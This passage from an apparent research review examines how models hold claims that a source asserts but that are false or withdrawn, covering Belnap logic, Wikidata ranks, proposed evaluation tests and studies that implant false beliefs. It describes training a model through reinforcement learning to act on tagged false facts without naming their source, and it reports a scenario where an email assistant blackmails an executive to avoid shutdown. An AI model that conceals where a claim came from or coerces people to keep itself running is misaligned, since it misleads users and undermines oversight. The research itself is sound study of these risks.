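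The drawback is that Belnap's logic blocks a useful inference. From "the bridge opened in 1931 or 1934" and "it did not open in 1931", a person would conclude that it opened in 1934. The logic doesn't allow this conclusion, because the claim about 1931 might have the value "both", meaning true and false.

The four values also don't record the source or time of a report, so "both" doesn't show which source gave 1931. New reports only add to earlier ones, so denying a claim that was "true only" makes it "both", and a retraction can't return it to "neither". If a computer counted a document's claim and its "false" label as separate reports, it would also arrive at "both", although the writer intended only a denial.

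### Keeping a withdrawn entry

Wikidata, the public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, keeps claims that its editors reject. Each statement has one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. According to a 2022 version of Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors use the deprecated rank for statements known to contain errors and for statements that were once believed but never correct. The page's example is the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. A claim that was correct in its time, such as the name of a former mayor, keeps the normal rank and gets an end date.

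Wikidata still requires a deprecated statement to have a source that made the claim. It gives three reasons for keeping such statements: other editors can see that they shouldn't add them again, the database preserves the history of ideas, and its purpose is to report what sources say, whether or not they are right.

Ordinary queries leave out deprecated statements. But the query service also stores a fuller version with statements of every rank, and queries of that version return deprecated values too unless they exclude them. A program that copied the values without their ranks would turn withdrawn claims back into assertions.

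Wikidata can leave a claim out of its ordinary answers even when editors haven't rejected it. A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, a study of how the database marks doubtful information, pointed out that whether a statement appears as a plain triple depends on its rank and on whether any alternative ranks higher. If editors mark a school's 2021 student count as preferred, the 2012 count drops out of the ordinary answers, though it may be accurate.

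The deprecated rank is also only a loose fit for a strict retraction, because it is meant for known errors and a retracted claim may be true. Editors can record why they deprecated a claim, and readers need that reason to know whether to answer "no" or "I don't know".

### Four tests for a model

A language model has no ranks or quoted triples to inspect, so researchers have to infer from its answers how it holds a claim. Four tests would cover the main points:

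- **Plain question.** The model denies the claim when someone simply asks about it.
- **Source.** The model can report who asserted the claim.
- **Reasoning.** The model draws conclusions from the claim's falsity and doesn't use the claim as a premise.
- **Challenge.** The model keeps to its earlier answers when a user disputes them without offering new evidence.

These are written for a claim that a source asserts and the model should reject. The right answers are different in the other two situations.

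| Question | Source asserts it, reader rejects it | Evidence conflicts | Claim withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bridge open in 1931? | No, in 1934 | The sources disagree | I don't know |
| Who gave 1931 as the date? | The *Courier* | The *Courier*, against a letter from 1933 | The *Courier*, which withdrew it |
| Will the bridge be 100 years old in 2031? | No | Yes, if the *Courier* is right | I don't know |

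The model should also be able to reason within the source's account. If asked when the centenary falls according to the *Courier*, it should answer 2031. Researchers scoring answers must therefore distinguish "by the *Courier*'s date, 2031" from a plain "2031", since only the latter asserts the claim.

The tests should challenge both the disavowal and the attribution. One user might insist that the bridge did open in 1931, and a model that gives in has lost the disavowal. Another might insist that no newspaper ever said so, in which case giving in shows that the model has lost the attribution. The same model has to pass all the tests, because it can lose one part and keep the rest, much as people can remember a description but forget its "not".

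None of the studies of false labels and corrections ran all four tests in this form. The table shows what some of them tested, but not whether the models passed.

| Study | Plain question | Source | Reasoning | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Penman | yes | partly | partly | only by further training |
| Tian and Rizoiu | yes | no | yes | no |
| Thelwall | no | asked about retraction | no | no |
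| Sutradhar and Roger | yes | counted as a failure | yes | yes |

When the claims were plausible, Slocum and colleagues' labels had so little effect that the models failed even the plain question. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models could pass it but still fail on reasoning. Penman's models came closest to passing both the plain question and the source test. Those trained to treat documents as part of a safety test rejected the claims and sometimes named the organisation behind the safety test. But Penman did not test whether the models would stick to their answers if a user kept challenging them.

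Models do better when the labelled document is in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues' models classified such a document as false, but that is an easy version of the plain question and the source test, and it gives little evidence about the other two.

### A tag that makes a model accept a claim

Sutradhar and Roger trained models to believe whatever a tag in the prompt states, so they could study many false beliefs without finetuning a new model for each. A label that calls a claim false is meant to have the opposite effect.

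The researchers generated 10,280 false facts, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple and that a whale sank the *Titanic* in the Pacific. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on up to about 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. They excluded the tag before each document from the loss. Some tags contained true facts, so that the tag itself would not become a sign of falsehood. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that acted on the tagged fact without ever naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning.

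The model acted on new tagged facts without naming a source in 65% of its answers to simple questions after training on 100 facts, and in 86% after training on 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On two outside collections of false claims, the rate started lower but also rose with training.

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to test whether the model still represented the claims as false. The lens estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the final output, and lists the words that the activity would make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. They took one set of readings at the end of the tag, before the model had written anything.

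| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Trained to use the tag | false | 0.013 |
| Trained to use the tag | true | 0.010 |

The original model responded very differently to true and false facts, but after training the difference almost vanished. For comparison, models finetuned on documents about a single false fact scored 0.006 on that fact and 0.324 on false facts they had not been trained on.

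The model also became much more likely to assert the tagged claim from the beginning to the end of a conversation, even when challenged. In conversations with two challenges, the original model did so 0.6% of the time, or in about two of 320. The rate was 47% after training on the documents and 55% after the reinforcement learning. These rates include conversations in which the model rejected the claim at once, so they don't show how often the model gave up a claim it had first accepted.

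A low count of falsity words doesn't prove that the model believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case training had changed the model's internal activity too much for a lens fitted to the original model to work, and the results hardly changed. A more serious problem is that the count didn't always predict what the model would do. After the reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to hold on to claims with higher counts, as expected, but there was no clear relationship before it.

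The training also made the models less likely to register falsehoods in the system prompt outside the tag. On a separate set of untagged false statements there, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The effect was far stronger inside the tag, where the count was almost zero.

The original model came closer than the trained model to holding a claim as both asserted and disavowed. It registered the tagged claim as false, usually named the prompt as the source when it went along with the claim, and almost never defended the claim when challenged. Training weakened all three tendencies, as the researchers intended. But their scoring counts "according to the facts provided" as a failure, whereas the source test would count it as a pass.

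However, a model can name a claim's source without disavowing the claim. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Because it usually cited the source and still used the claim, it would do well on the source test but badly on the plain question.

### Asserting what the model represents as false

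A model can also assert a false claim in its own voice while its internal activity still favours the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this mismatch was associated with misconduct in unrelated conversations.

They first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mild error was Madrid and an extreme one was "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". The answers contained no harmful advice. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became.

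The trained models' written answers were about as wrong as those in their training data, but when the models had to choose among six options, their probabilities still favoured the correct one.

The second experiment was closer to an ordinary update, in which a developer changes a single fact. The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model knew, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and trained a separate model on a false version of each. They then used a truth probe to measure how much of the old belief was left:

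S = [mean score of the true statements − mean score of the implanted false statements] / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 3, the false ones average 1 and s is 0.5, S is 4, and the model still represents the truth much more strongly than the implanted claim. If S is below zero, the implanted claim has overtaken the truth.

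All the models asserted the false version, but those with higher values of S were more misaligned. The correlation between S and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 seems to exclude the model for a fact about Pluto, which was more misaligned than its value of S predicted.

The results also depended on how the researchers presented a falsehood when generating training answers. For one set, they told a model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. Training on the second set left less of the old belief in place, and produced less misalignment for all 12 facts on one group of test questions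 and for 11 on another.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what a model states and what it represents. The comparison between the two sets of answers supports this better than the correlation does, because it holds the fact constant. But the sets differed in more than the belief they produced. At the same value of S, models trained on answers produced under the instruction to be incorrect were still more misaligned, so surviving belief can't fully explain the misalignment. Those answers also scored higher on a measure of sycophancy, which may be an effect of the instruction.

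The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the 12-fact experiment, misalignment was worst where the truth probe still separated the true claim clearly from the false one. In the experiment with levels of wrongness, the probe separated them less clearly as the errors and the misalignment got worse, and only the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. Whether the most misaligned models "still believed" the truth therefore depends on the measure. Both experiments used only question-and-answer training with LoRA adapters, so the results may not carry over to training on synthetic documents.

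### Why honest attribution is different

These models don't hold a claim as both asserted and disavowed the way a careful reader does. Their training answers never attributed the false claim to anyone, and the researchers screened out answers that hinted that the claim was wrong. The model's answers therefore assert p, and any disavowal exists only in its internal activity. A model that holds ist(Courier, p) ∧ ¬p would answer that the *Courier* gave the date as 1931 and that the date is wrong. A probe might show that both models represent the date as false, but only the first model's answer would mislead the user.

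Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on the true version of each fact, and these models behaved about as well as the original, so believing the truth evidently does not cause the bad behavior. If the conflict between statement and belief causes it, honest attribution should also be safe, because it involves no such conflict.

Sutradhar and Roger's second stage seems to carry a related risk because it rewards a model for leaving out where a claim came from. Their one test of misconduct showed no sign of harm. In a scenario where an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the original Qwen3.6-27B did so in 121 of 240 runs and the trained version in 33 of 240. However, the scenario was not designed to test for this risk, and the trained models may have had little to conceal because they had come to accept the tagged claims.

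A third set of answers in the 12-fact experiment would test attribution. The questions and false claims would stay the same, but each answer would attribute the claim to a source and then reject it, as in "The *Courier* reported 1931, but the bridge opened in 1934". If the conflict between statement and belief causes misalignment, models trained on these answers should behave like those trained on the truth. If they became misaligned anyway, repeated exposure to the false claim would be a more likely cause. Running the four tests on the same models would show whether they had learned only the claim, or also its source and that it is false.
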